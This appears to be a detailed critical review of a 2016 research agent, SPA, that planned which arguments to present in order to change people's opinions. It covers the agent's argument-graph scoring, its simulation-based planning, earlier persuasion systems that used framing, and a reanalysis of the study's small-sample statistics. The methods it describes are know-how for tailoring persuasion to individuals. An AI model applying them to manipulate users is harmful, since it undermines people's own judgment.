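# Rosenfeld and Kraus's 2016 argumentative agent for persuading people

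## What was the agent built to do, and what had been tried before?

SPA, short for Strategical POMDP Agent, was a computer program designed to change a person's opinion or choice by arguing with them in a text conversation. Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, built it and presented it at the 2016 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. At each turn, SPA chose which argument to present next. Rosenfeld and Kraus reported that it persuaded people significantly more often than a simpler program that picked at random among relevant supporting arguments, and that it did no worse than people persuading each other. A preliminary workshop report, *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion* (2016), described more attitude change with SPA than with two simpler agents.

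### The basic concepts

*Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, an earlier paper by Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015), contains an example that introduces the ideas behind the program. A couple is deciding whether to buy an SUV. One spouse wants to buy it, and the other objects that it is too expensive. The spouse who wants the car is the persuader, the party trying to change a view or choice. The spouse who objects is the persuadee.

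The persuader could answer that banks offer good car loans, or that SUVs are very safe. The arguments on the other side are that interest rates on car loans will be high and that taxes on SUVs are high. An argument graph shows each statement as a circle, with an arrow to the statement it bears on, and marks each arrow as an attack or a support. Here, "good loans are available" attacks "too expensive", "interest rates will be high" attacks "good loans are available", and "SUVs are safe" supports buying the car.

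Argumentation theory, the formal study of such graphs, has rules for working out which arguments are "justified", meaning that they survive the attacks on them. There are several competing definitions, but roughly, an argument is justified if nothing attacks it or if other justified arguments defeat all its attackers.

The graph leaves out what the persuadee is thinking. A spouse who says "too expensive" may be worried about money, or may dislike big cars and be using the price as an excuse. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of this kind of problem, in which someone must choose a sequence of actions while the true state is hidden. The persuader assigns a probability to each possible state, picks an argument, and updates the probabilities after hearing the reply. Suppose the persuader considers the two explanations equally likely, mentions a cheap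 loan, and hears "I would still hate parking it". If 60% of people who dislike big cars would say that, and 10% of people worried about money would, the probability of dislike rises from 50% to 86% (0.6 divided by 0.7), and there is little point in talking more about loans.

A POMDP also assigns rewards to outcomes, in this case agreement to buy. Solving one means finding a policy, a rule that, for any set of probabilities, picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the conversation. Sometimes the best action is one that won't persuade the person by itself but will prompt a reply that shows their real objection.

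An agent also has to interpret what the persuadee types. Experimenters often gave this job to a person in a Wizard of Oz set-up, where a hidden human does part of the system's work. For example, the human would read "where would we find that kind of money?" and tell the program that the persuadee had used the argument "too expensive". This lets researchers test the choice of arguments before they have solved language understanding, but the results then depend partly on the human.

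### Formal models without people

Rosenfeld and Kraus objected that earlier research on automated persuasion made unnatural assumptions about how people interact, which left its use outside the laboratory in doubt. One example is the closest formal forerunner of their agent, SPA: *Optimization of Probabilistic Argumentation With Markov Decision Models* (Hadoux, Beynier and colleagues, 2015), which treats a debate as a turn-based game. Each debater has a list of rules of the form "if these arguments are on the table, you may add that one", and must apply one whenever possible. The persuader does not know which arguments the opponent privately holds, but does know the opponent's rules and the probability of each reaction. In the paper's worked example, about whether competitive video gaming is a sport, the opponent answers the opening claim with "it is not a physical activity" 80% of the time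 and with "the International Olympic Committee does not list it" the other 20%.

Given all that, a computer can calculate the best policy against an opponent who is neither predictable nor especially clever, which was an advance on methods that assume optimal play. The main weakness is the need for probabilities. Hadoux and colleagues suggested getting them from experts or records of earlier debates, but their experiments measured computing time and involved no human debaters. Computing time was also a serious problem. The gaming example, with eight arguments, has about 4.3 billion states as an ordinary POMDP. Hadoux and colleagues greatly shrank such problems by using the fact that both sides can see the public part of the debate and by removing moves that could not matter. Even so, their generated test debates took under a second to solve with six arguments, 45 seconds with eight and more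 than half an hour with nine. They thought it very unlikely that the method could handle more than about a dozen arguments.

Hunter's *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, presented at the same conference, took a different approach, in which only the system presents arguments. The system keeps a model of the user, updates it during the dialogue, and uses it to choose what to present, including counterarguments to things the user probably believes. It was intended for persuading people about matters like diet, drinking and exercise. Planning is presumably easier when the user never presents arguments, but such dialogues are quite different from how people persuade each other.

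### How people choose arguments

A more basic question was whether argumentation theory describes how people argue at all. Rosenfeld and Kraus knew of only two papers that had compared the formal theories with human reasoning, and neither had tried to predict which arguments people would use. Their own 2015 study tried to make such predictions in three settings.

In the simplest experiment, 64 American crowdworkers and 78 Israeli computer science students read six short exchanges like the one about the SUV and chose the next line from four options. In the SUV exchange, the subject had to speak for the spouse who wants the car. "Good loans are available" is the only option that is not justified, because high interest rates attack it and nothing answers them. It was also the most popular choice, at 37%. Another 35% chose the taxes, even though they were supposed to be defending the purchase.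 Both options bear directly on the last thing said, whereas safety is a good reason to buy the car but changes the subject. Across all six exchanges, people chose a justified argument 67.3% of the time, which is less than the 75% that random choice would have given in the SUV exchange.

The more telling evidence comes from free conversation, in transcripts of 33 telephone calls about capital punishment and 31 about trial by jury. Rosenfeld and Kraus drew up an argument graph for each topic, with 30 arguments on capital punishment and 20 on trial by jury, and worked out which arguments were justified under three standard definitions. Of the arguments the speakers used, 41 to 43% were justified, depending on the definition. Choosing arguments at random would have done about as well, since 40% of all the arguments in the capital punishment graph and 50% of those in the jury graph were justified.

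One could object that this depends on graphs the researchers drew themselves, and that a speaker on the telephone may not have thought of the better arguments. The third setting partly addresses the second objection. In it, 144 students argued in pairs about flu vaccination using only a fixed list of 40 arguments, which they could see in full. Half of the listed arguments were justified, compared with between 41 and 49% of the arguments the students used.

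Rosenfeld and Kraus turned to machine learning. Their model used how many arguments support or attack a candidate argument, how many arrows separate it from the last argument and from the main question, whether it backs up what the speaker has already said, which side the speaker seems to be on, and who spoke last. On capital punishment, the model's top three predictions included the speaker's next argument 71 to 76% of the time, depending on how far into the conversation the predictions began. Three random guesses out of thirty would succeed 10% of the time. A stronger baseline is a simple statistical model that only records which argument tends to follow which. Rosenfeld and Kraus scored both models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the right answer in the model's list, so a perfect predictor scores 1. The learned model scored 0.48 on capital punishment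 and 0.58 on trial by jury, while the simple one scored 0.36 on both. This moderate improvement came from fewer than 30 training conversations per topic.

They also used the model as an adviser in 102 further chats about flu vaccination. One student in each pair saw three suggested arguments after every turn, while a hidden expert matched the typed sentences to the list of 40 arguments. Six versions of the adviser were each tested in 17 chats. The best version suggested the two most likely arguments plus the one closest to the last thing said, and on average 62% of the arguments its students used were ones it had suggested. The figure was 11% for a version that suggested justified arguments, about the same as for one that suggested arguments at random (10%).

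The study did not record whether anyone's opinion changed, so it did not measure persuasion, and the arguments people are likely to use are often ones they already believe. It mattered for SPA because a program that plans a conversation needs to predict the other party's replies. Formal work had taken the probabilities as given, but the study offered a way to learn them from human conversations, with 20 to 40 arguments per topic.

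### Earlier programs that argued with people

Rosenfeld and Kraus claimed that SPA was a first only "within the context of strategical argumentation", the study of which argument to use when. They needed the qualification because programs built to persuade people in conversation had existed for years.

Andrews, Manandhar and De Boni (2008), in *Argumentative Human Computer Dialogue for Automated Persuasion*, used the Desert Survival task, in which people imagine that their plane has crashed in the desert and rank items such as a knife, a compass and a map by usefulness. Their program then argued for a different ranking. It used something very like an argument graph, in which links show which facts support which. For example, "The rescuers know where you are" supports staying near the wreck, which supports ranking the air map lower. A planner searched for a route through these links from facts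 the user would readily accept to the proposed change in ranking. A second component, which borrowed from chatbot techniques, classified each reply as agreement or disagreement. It defended a disputed point if it could, and otherwise dropped the point and called for a new plan. A human operator helped during development, but the program ran by itself in the evaluation. The participants believed that they were chatting with people.

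Each of the 16 participants talked to both the full program and a version without the second component. Andrews and colleagues measured persuasion by counting the pairs of items that the user and the program ranked in opposite orders, before and after each conversation. On average, the number of such pairs fell by 1.33 with the full program and rose by 0.47 with the limited version. The difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and participants did not find the full program any more persuasive.

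The second number doesn't fit the paper's description of the experiment, however. According to the paper, the program always argued for the exact reverse of the user's initial ranking. A user who starts in complete disagreement cannot move further away, so the score should never fall below zero. Either the program did not always argue for the reverse ranking, or the score was not calculated as described. Conversations with the full program also lasted longer, about twelve minutes against eight and a half, which could account for some of the effect. The experiment is an unreliable measure of persuasive power, but it is a clear enough precedent for a program that puts linked arguments to people and is scored on whether they change their choices.

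The other half of SPA's method, the POMDP, also had a precedent in work on persuading people. In *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing*, Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2014) built an artificial camera salesperson. They built a simulated customer from 34 role-played conversations in which experienced shop staff tried to sell customers one particular camera out of five. The program then learned its policy over 10,000 simulated conversations. The reward at each turn was the plain average of the customer's satisfaction, success in selling the target camera, and how natural the exchange was. The system was "cooperative" because it earned reward for pleasing the customer as well as for making the sale. Its actions included framing, which means describing a camera in emotionally charged words, good or bad.

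Thirteen people then played the customer in four conversations each, one for each way of choosing the salesperson's actions: at random, by a policy without framing, by the full policy, or by a human. The full policy earned more reward than the random choice or the policy without framing, and almost as much as the human. That human was the paper's first author, who had spent about a year analysing camera sales conversations but had no formal sales experience, so the result doesn't show that the policy was almost as good as a professional salesperson. The conversations also relied heavily on a hidden human operator, who labelled what the customer said, picked one of six sentences that the program retrieved, and corrected the sentence where it was hard to understand.

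In a follow-up, *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System*, Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues replaced the wizard with software and moved the conversation to text. They acknowledged that the wizard might have made the earlier system look better than it was. Again, 13 people had four conversations each, and the ordering was much the same, with users judging about 77% of the full policy's responses to be correct. They called this the first fully automatic cooperative persuasive dialogue system. The claim depends on the word "cooperative", since the desert program had already run without a wizard in its evaluation.

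SPA was new in combining three things. It chose specific arguments from a graph by planning over a person's uncertain reactions, it drew on data about how people actually argue, and it was tested on people. Earlier programs had already tried to persuade people by conversation, and one of them, the camera system, had used a POMDP with real users. But the camera system chose among 13 general actions, such as "say something good about camera A" or "ask a question", and did not represent which arguments attack or support which others. The desert program did have linked arguments, but it followed a plan until the user disagreed and did not take probable replies into account in advance. Hadoux and colleagues used an argument graph and probabilities but did not test their method on people.

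## How did the agent decide which argument to use?

SPA chose its arguments using simulations. Before it talked to anyone, it ran thousands of conversations with made-up persuadees to find which arguments tended to leave them most in favour of the claim under discussion. For this, Rosenfeld and Kraus needed a way to score a person's support for the claim, and made-up persuadees who behaved enough like real people.

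### Scoring a person's support

The score comes from a Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Framework (WBAF), a graph whose arguments are connected by links. "Bipolar" means that some links are attacks and others are supports. Each link has a weight W, and each argument has a belief B. One argument, ω (omega), is the claim under discussion.

Belief and weight measure different things. In the SUV example, someone might be sure SUVs are safe (high belief) but think safety is a poor reason to buy one (low weight). Two people can therefore know the same arguments and still have different WBAFs.

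A formula called the valuation, v, then gives each argument a single number. The number for the topic, v(ω), stands for the person's overall support for the claim. To value an argument, start with everything that directly attacks or supports it. Each of these passes on its own value or the weight of its link, whichever is smaller, so an argument worth 0.9 on a link of weight 0.3 passes on 0.3. Each number x passed on is converted to (x + 1)/2, and the converted numbers are added up separately for attacks and supports. The value of the argument is then

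v = max{ 1/(1 + attack total) − 1/(1 + support total), belief }.

If nothing attacks or supports an argument, both fractions equal 1, their difference is 0, and the value is simply the belief.

Most of this formula is older than SPA. *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, a longer journal article by Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016), uses a rule that Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex published in 2005. The rule has the same sums and difference of fractions, but no weights, beliefs or max. In the SUV graph, nothing attacks or supports "interest rates will be high", so its value is 0. It attacks "good loans are available" with a converted strength of 0.5, which gives the loan argument a value of 1/1.5 − 1, or −0.33. Carrying the calculation up the graph gives 0.08 for "too expensive" and −0.02 for buying the car. These values depend only on the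 shape of the graph, so they are the same for everybody. Adding beliefs and weights allowed them to differ from person to person.

### An example that does not match the formula

The paper on SPA illustrates the valuation with a student who is considering a master's degree. Argument a has a belief of 0.1 and no support, and the attack on it has a strength of 0.5. The attack converts to 0.75, and 1/1.75 − 1 is −0.43. The belief is larger, so v(a) = 0.1. Applying the same method to the rest of the graph gives v(ω) = 0.53, just above the stated belief of 0.5 in ω.

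The paper, however, gives v(a) = −0.43, which is the result without the max, as in the older rule. The difference matters because each value is used to calculate the next one up, and −0.43 converts to 0.29, while 0.1 converts to 0.55. The paper's values for ω after some arguments have been removed don't fit the stated belief of 0.5 either, since the formula makes that belief the minimum. Perhaps only the example is wrong, but the program may have used a different rule from the printed one. The consequences below follow from the printed rule.

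### What the formula rewards

Because of the max, attacks can never lower an argument's value below the person's belief in that argument alone. If the student believes to degree 0.6 that a master's degree is a waste of time, no number of counterarguments will bring that objection below 0.6.

A rebuttal can only cancel the extra value that an objection gets from its supporting arguments. Take an objection with a belief of 0.3 and one supporting argument that passes on 0.8. Its value is 0.47, and a rebuttal that also passes on 0.8 brings it back down to 0.3. Without the supporting argument, the objection's value would be 0.3 with or without the rebuttal. An agent that maximises v(ω) under this rule therefore has no reason to answer an objection that rests only on the person's conviction.

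Such objections also limit the effect of supporting arguments. If the student fully believes one argument against the degree and gives its link full weight, the attack total is 1 and the first fraction is 1/2. v(ω) then cannot exceed 0.5, however many supporting arguments the agent adds.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, proposed principles that rules of this kind should satisfy. They do not discuss SPA, but two of the principles are useful for judging it. One of them, "weakening", requires an argument to end up below its basic strength if its attackers outweigh its supporters. If belief counts as basic strength, SPA's rule fails. They showed that an established rule called QuAD fails too. In their example, where two attackers face one supporter, QuAD raises one argument's strength from 0.2 to 0.42 and lowers another's from 0.7 to 0.48.

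Under SPA's rule, a counterargument never reduces anyone's belief, which is hard to justify, especially in a program designed to change minds. People often keep beliefs they cannot defend, so one could argue that a rule meant to describe them should not be judged by a principle of good reasoning. This justifies some resistance to counterarguments, but it is a weaker reason for ruling out any effect.

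Under the other principle, "neutrality", worthless attackers and supporters should have no effect. SPA's rule violates this principle, and the violation is harder to excuse. A supporter that passes on 0 still adds 0.5 to the support total. If the student's belief in ω is 0.1 and the agent offers a supporting argument that she does not believe at all, v(ω) rises to 0.33. A second such argument raises it to 0.5, the same as one argument that she fully believes and considers fully relevant. Half credit for 0 made sense in the older rule, where 0 was the middle of a scale from −1 to 1, but in SPA's rule 0 means no belief.

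### The conversation as a POMDP

In SPA's POMDP, the hidden state is the persuadee's WBAF, including how strongly she believes each argument and how much weight she gives each link. At each turn, the agent presents an argument, which she adds to her graph with her own belief and weights, and then observes her reply. The reward is v(ω) at the end of the conversation, discounted more the longer the dialogue lasts.

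The discount matters because another supporting argument always raises the value the formula gives. Suppose that nothing attacks ω, that the persuadee's belief in it is low, and that each supporting argument passes on 0.5. One argument gives v(ω) = 0.43, two give 0.60, three give 0.69 and four give 0.75. If each extra argument reduced the remaining reward by 10% (an invented figure), the third would be worth presenting and the fourth would not.

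Rosenfeld and Kraus used sampling because solving this POMDP exactly would take too much computation. Even with only 20 arguments and three levels of belief in each (low, medium or high), there would be about 3.5 billion combinations of beliefs, before counting the link weights.

### Making up a persuadee

Rosenfeld and Kraus's Algorithm 1 creates a plausible persuadee by sampling a weighted bipolar argumentation framework (WBAF), using records of human dialogues on the topic and answers to two questionnaires. Each run creates a different persuadee, and many runs create a population for the program to practise on. This population replaces the probabilities that Hadoux and colleagues' earlier formal method needed as input. It can only reflect the people who supplied the data, so a persuadee with an unusual reason for her view may resemble nobody in it.

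Algorithm 2 simulates what that person says next. Following Rosenfeld and Kraus's 2015 prediction study, it uses a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. According to the journal article, the inputs to such a model include the last two arguments from each side and a "proneness" score from 0 to 1 that measures the speaker's leaning. The score is 1 or 0 if the speaker has stated her opinion, and otherwise it is the share of her arguments that support the claim. The model gives a probability for each possible next argument.

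In the journal article, prediction accuracy rose to between 88 and 91% when a speaker made several arguments in a row, because the later argument always supported the one before it. Those easy cases raise the overall accuracy, but SPA mostly needed to predict how someone would answer the other side's argument, which must be harder than the overall figures suggest. The training conversations were also between people, and a program that picks arguments differently than people do may get different replies.

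### Searching for a policy

Rosenfeld and Kraus looked for a good policy using POMCP, a method that Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP builds a tree of possible histories. For SPA, a history is a sequence such as "the agent presented the salary argument, and the student replied that she has no time".

Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden state, which in this case is a made-up persuadee. The program picks an argument, simulates a reply, moves to the matching point in the tree, and repeats. When the conversation reaches a history not yet in the tree, the standard method adds it and finishes the simulation with a simple rule, such as choosing at random. The final reward updates the average reward for every choice made along the way.

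Within the tree, the method picks the action with the highest value of

V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)).

Here V(ha) is the average result of taking action a after history h, N(h) is the number of visits to that history, and N(ha) is the number of times the action was tried after it. The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose that, in 100 visits, one argument has averaged 0.60 over 80 tries and another has averaged 0.55 over 5 tries. With c = 0.1, their scores are 0.62 and 0.65, so the search tries the second argument again in case its lower average was bad luck.

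POMCP suits this problem because it only needs a simulator that produces examples, and Algorithms 1 and 2 provide one. It also has a simple way of learning about the hidden state from a real reply, which is to keep the simulated states that led to the same reply and drop the others. If a student says "I have no time" and many of the simulated students who said the same cared little about salary, the remaining population will care less about salary than before.

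Silver and Veness proved that the search converges on the best policy for any POMDP of limited length, given enough simulations and a correct starting belief about the hidden state. For SPA, that would mean the best policy against the simulated persuadees, who could still differ from real people.

SPA's training also used fairly few simulations. Silver and Veness designed POMCP to run during the task, and could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second on their test problems. Rosenfeld and Kraus trained SPA in advance for 72 hours, running more than 22,700 simulated sessions, or about one every eleven seconds. (*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a later system that ran a related search in real time.) With 20 arguments available to each side, two arguments and two replies can form 160,000 possible sequences. The search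 doesn't need to visit them all because it concentrates on likely replies and promising arguments, but its estimates for later turns were probably based on few examples.

### What "strategy" amounts to

Rosenfeld and Kraus's model gave the agent little ability to plan how each argument would prepare for the next, although they called the agent "strategical", which suggests such planning. This is an interpretation of the formulas rather than Rosenfeld and Kraus's own description.

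The agent learns about the persuadee's state from her replies, but the replies do not change that state. The final v(ω) depends on which arguments the agent has added to her graph, and the order in which it adds them does not affect the graph. If the agent tells the student that graduates earn more and then that the timetable is flexible, her final support is the same as if it had mentioned the timetable first. The model does not represent the benefit a human persuader might get from opening with a point of agreement to build trust, or from leaving a sensitive subject until the other person has relaxed.

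The order of the arguments can still matter, because the discount makes it better to present strong ones early and then stop. An early argument may also prompt a reply that helps the agent choose the next one, as with the spouse who would hate parking the SUV.

The agent's task was to find the few arguments that add most to v(ω) for the person it was talking to. This is more like diagnosis than chess, where the opponent's moves change the position. Planning helps more when people differ more and their replies reveal more about them. If nearly everyone found the same three arguments strongest, a fixed list would work about as well as planning.

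### The human share of the work

People did much of the language processing. Before training, a human had to annotate the recorded dialogues, using a method from the earlier prediction research that Rosenfeld and Kraus describe in the journal article. An expert read five conversations to get a sense of the arguments, then labeled every statement in all the conversations as an argument, an opinion or something else. The expert then decided which arguments attacked or supported others, asked a second expert about doubtful cases, and rewrote each conversation as a sequence of arguments and opinions.

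SPA's conversations used a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a human matched each typed reply to an argument on the known list. The human could also add words such as "However" to make SPA's next argument fit the conversation. SPA did not interpret sentences or write new ones.

The matching step affected which arguments the program chose as well as how smoothly the chat ran. If the student typed "I'm not sure I could manage it", the human had to decide whether she meant money, time or ability, and the program updated its probabilities from that decision.

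## Did it change people's minds, and how strong is the evidence?

In both experiments that Rosenfeld and Kraus reported in 2016, more people changed their answers after talking to SPA than after talking to the baseline agent. But the groups were small, and the difference was three people in one experiment and two in the other. The paper reports a statistically significant result (p below 0.05) for the first experiment, but the standard test doesn't give that result when applied to the printed counts.

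### The two experiments

In the first experiment, students rated their opinion of enrolling for a master's degree on a scale that included negative, neutral, positive and very positive. They then discussed the question by text, 15 with SPA and 15 with the baseline agent, and gave a second rating.

In the second experiment, participants chose between cake and an energy bar. Again, 15 people talked to each agent, and Rosenfeld and Kraus counted how many changed their choice. The participants then received the snack they had chosen.

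For comparison, Rosenfeld and Kraus used conversations in which people had argued with each other about the same two questions. The table shows how many people changed their rating or choice.

| | With SPA | With the baseline agent | With another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 4 of 15 (27%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 15 of 56 (27%) |
| Cake or energy bar | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |

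Rosenfeld and Kraus described their field experiments as extensive, with more than 100 subjects. The counts add up to 144, but only 30 of those people talked to their agent, SPA. Another 30 talked to the baseline agent, and the other 84 argued with each other.

Participants filled in a questionnaire a week before their conversation. The gap made them less likely to remember their earlier answers and repeat them out of consistency, but it also gave them time to change their minds for unrelated reasons. Such changes should have affected both agents' groups about equally, so they add noise to the comparison without favouring SPA.

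### How good was the baseline?

The baseline agent chose at random among arguments that supported its side and were relevant at that point in the conversation. Rosenfeld and Kraus took the idea of relevance from their 2015 prediction study, where they measured it by the number of links between two arguments in the graph.

The 2015 study gave some evidence that using relevance was sensible. One of its advisers relied on relevance alone, suggesting the three arguments closest to the last one. On average, 47% of its users' arguments were ones it had suggested, compared with 26% for an adviser that used only the prediction model and 3% for one that deliberately suggested the least related arguments. Of the 17 people who used the relevance-only adviser, 12 said it had helped them and five were neutral.

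But those users wanted arguments for their own side, and an argument that feels natural to make may do little to persuade the person who hears it. The baseline was probably good at staying on topic, but whether it could persuade people was unknown.

### Who moved

None of the four students who changed their rating with SPA had been against enrolling. Three went from positive to very positive, and the fourth started from neutral. The one student who changed their rating with the baseline agent went from negative to neutral.

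SPA's lead over the baseline agent depends on counting as persuaded the three students who already liked the idea and came to like it more. The baseline agent weakened one student's opposition, while SPA weakened none. At most one student went from not being in favour to being in favour after talking to SPA.

There is a reasonable case for counting shifts from positive to very positive. Many people feel positive about a master's degree but never apply, and a stronger feeling might lead them to do so. SPA's reward also didn't distinguish between winning over an opponent and encouraging a supporter. But "persuading people" suggests more than strengthening a view they already hold, and someone between the two answers might choose "positive" the first time and "very positive" the second without having changed their mind.

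The pattern fits SPA's formula for scoring support, which limits how far supporting arguments can raise the score of someone who firmly believes an objection. But with only 15 people, this could be a coincidence. By chance, one agent could also have had more students who were already leaning towards a degree.

The snack experiment doesn't have this problem because there were only two options, so anyone who changed their choice reversed it. SPA got three people to do this, and the baseline agent got one.

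### Could it have been chance?

Fisher's exact test is the usual test for counts this small. It is based on the assumption that the choice of agent made no difference. In that case, the five students in the first experiment who changed their rating would have done so with either agent, and were split four to one between the agents by chance.

There are 142,506 ways to pick five people out of 30. In 20,475 of them, four of the five are in SPA's group, and in 3,003 all five are. A split at least this favourable to SPA would therefore happen by chance 23,478 times in 142,506, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 16%. The two-sided p-value, which researchers normally report, also includes equally lopsided splits in the baseline's favour and is 33%. Both are above the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

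The table below gives the same calculation for the other comparisons. The paper does not report these figures, which are calculated from its printed counts. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA and baseline, master's degree | +20 | −8 to +46 | 0.33 |
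| SPA and baseline, snack | +13 | −13 to +39 | 0.60 |
| SPA and baseline, both experiments pooled | +17 | −2 to +35 | 0.15 |
| People and baseline, master's degree | +20 | −5 to +34 | 0.16 |

None of these p-values is close to 0.05, and neither is the one-sided value of 0.09 for people against the baseline. Pooling the experiments (seven of 30 against two of 30) is rough, because a changed rating and a changed snack are different outcomes. It is the comparison most favorable to SPA, but the difference is still not significant at the 0.05 level.

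One student moved in the baseline group, so SPA would have needed to move at least seven of its 15 students to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Moving six would have given 0.08.

Rosenfeld and Kraus may have run a test they didn't describe, perhaps one that accounted for the size of each change. The choice between standard tests for comparing two proportions doesn't explain the discrepancy. Even a chi-squared test without the usual small-sample correction, which finds significance too easily with counts like these, gives p = 0.14.

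The baseline's success rate of one in 15 is an estimate from 15 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. A calculation that mistakenly treats the rate as exactly one in 15 gives a 0.015 chance of four or more successes in SPA's group, which is below 0.05. Nothing indicates that Rosenfeld and Kraus made this mistake.

Rosenfeld and Kraus had reported Fisher's test accurately a year earlier, which makes the 2016 figure more puzzling. In the 2015 study, all 17 users of their best adviser said it had helped them, compared with 12 of 17 for each of the two next-best advisers. They reported a p-value of 0.04, and recalculating it gives 0.044.

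### What the small numbers do and don't rule out

The experiment was too small to determine whether SPA was better than the baseline, so the p-value of 0.33 is not evidence that it was no better. If the true rates had been the ones observed, 27% and 7%, an experiment with 15 people per group would have produced a significant result only about one time in six. Rosenfeld and Kraus would have needed about 60 people with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

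Significant results from small experiments also tend to overstate the effect. With 15 people in each group, a difference can be significant only if it is at least five people, or 33 percentage points. If the agent really persuaded an extra 10% of people, it could have reached significance only through a lucky result that overstated its effect more than threefold.

If every success rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely for each agent beforehand, the counts from the first experiment would give a probability of about 91% that SPA's true rate was higher than the baseline's. That starting assumption is generous, because it treats very large differences between the agents as quite likely, and persuasion is usually difficult. Someone who expected the two agents to perform about equally would end up less confident that SPA was better.

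The second experiment's results also lean toward SPA, which strengthens the evidence a little. It seems more likely than not that SPA was more persuasive, but the advantage could be anywhere from trivial to very large. This is a respectable result for a pilot study, but much weaker than the claim that SPA persuaded people "significantly more often".

### Was it as good as a person?

Rosenfeld and Kraus also claimed that SPA did no worse than people do when they persuade each other. The rates were almost identical on the master's degree (4 of 15 and 15 of 56), and SPA's rate was higher on the snack. But finding no significant difference doesn't show that the rates are equal, especially when one group has only 15 people.

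For the master's degree, the 95% interval for the difference between SPA and people runs from about −20 to +27 percentage points, so SPA could have been much worse or much better than people. For the snack, the interval is −12 to +35.

The baseline agent makes the weakness of this reasoning clearer. It also did not differ significantly from people in either experiment, so by the same standard it was "no worse than people." Yet in the first experiment it changed the mind of one student in 15, compared with about four in 15 for people.

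To show that an agent is no less persuasive than people, researchers normally decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference excludes a larger one. If Rosenfeld and Kraus had accepted a shortfall of 10 percentage points, and SPA and people both really changed 27% of ratings, the experiment would have needed about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a larger shortfall.

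More participants would not have solved every problem, because Rosenfeld and Kraus did not randomly assign students to talk to either SPA or another student. The human conversations came from the data they had collected earlier to build SPA. Differences in who took part, when they did so and what they expected could therefore have biased the comparison in either direction.

The task also differed. SPA had one goal and no opinion of its own to defend. In the human conversations, each student was both persuader and persuadee, and some may have had little interest in winning. Those conversations fairly represent how people ordinarily discuss a decision, but they don't show how well a person would do if asked to take SPA's role.

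The comparison with SPA also depends on whether changes are counted by person or by conversation. Neither way is obviously wrong, since both people in a human conversation might change their minds. Of the 56 students, who made 28 pairs, 15 changed their ratings. That is about one in four students, roughly the same as SPA's rate, but it is also about one change for every two conversations, which is about twice SPA's rate.

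### What the design could show

The experiments had strengths, some of them uncommon in this field at the time. SPA had to respond to live replies from people who could say what they liked. The snack experiment also recorded what people chose, which is stronger evidence than a stated opinion. Someone might say "very positive" just to please the experimenter, but switching from cake to an energy bar, or the other way round, changes which snack they get.

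The comparison was well chosen too. The baseline agent also held a conversation and used the same kind of arguments, so any real advantage SPA had over it must have something to do with which arguments SPA chose and when it used them. If Rosenfeld and Kraus had compared SPA with no conversation, a difference could have come simply from hearing arguments about master's degrees.

SPA could have beaten a random choice of arguments just by learning which ones most people find convincing. The experiments did not include an agent that presented those arguments in a fixed order, so even a large and significant advantage would not have shown that planning or adapting to the individual was responsible.

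The hidden human operator is another possible source of error. An operator who knew which agent was running and hoped SPA would do well could have unintentionally interpreted ambiguous replies in ways that helped it. The usual protection is to keep the operator from knowing which agent will receive the interpretation.

The study also had no follow-up. The second rating measured how a student felt right after a conversation about the merits of a master's degree, while the arguments were fresh, but not whether the feeling lasted until the next day or whether any of the four students enrolled. This matters less for the snack, because the choice was over once the participant had taken the food. But a single snack is little evidence of whether someone's eating habits would change.

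### The workshop version

The preliminary report, *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion*, compared SPA with two baseline agents. Rosenfeld presented it in April 2016 at a seminar on natural language argumentation at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The abstract doesn't describe SPA's advantage as significant.

The conference results include only one baseline agent. A second could have been dropped for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of participants or a lack of space. But the number of comparisons matters when the evidence is this thin, because an agent compared with several baselines has more chances to beat one of them by luck.

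The workshop result also can't be treated as independent confirmation. The two reports came out in the same year and describe the same agent, and the preliminary experiments may have included some of the same students. If so, the agreement between the reports adds no evidence beyond the counts of four in 15 and one in 15.

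## What has later research found about machines that choose arguments?

Later studies have found that machines can persuade people about as well as other people can, and sometimes better. In the largest study, tailoring messages to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Choosing carefully among possible messages increased persuasion moderately for some systems and very little for others.

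### The closest successor

The closest later test of SPA's approach is *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, which Hadoux and colleagues published in a journal in 2023. They cite SPA as one of several attempts to use machine learning to find argument strategies. Their system argued with participants about whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year, always taking the side the participant opposed. Participants picked their replies from a menu, so the system didn't need a hidden person to interpret them.

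The system used ratings from 80 other people per argument to estimate how strongly each person believed each of its 146 arguments. It also used each person's personality, age and similar facts to predict which concerns mattered most to them, such as student finances or fairness. Before each move, it simulated 1,000 continuations of the conversation and chose the counterarguments with the best expected result, which took a few seconds at most. The baseline system picked counterarguments at random.

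Participants rated their view on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after the conversation. The average shift towards the system's side was 0.162 among the 126 people who talked to the strategic system and 0.139 among the 119 who talked to the baseline. With the strategic system, 52% of people moved towards its position and 41% moved away, compared with 49% and 37% for the baseline.

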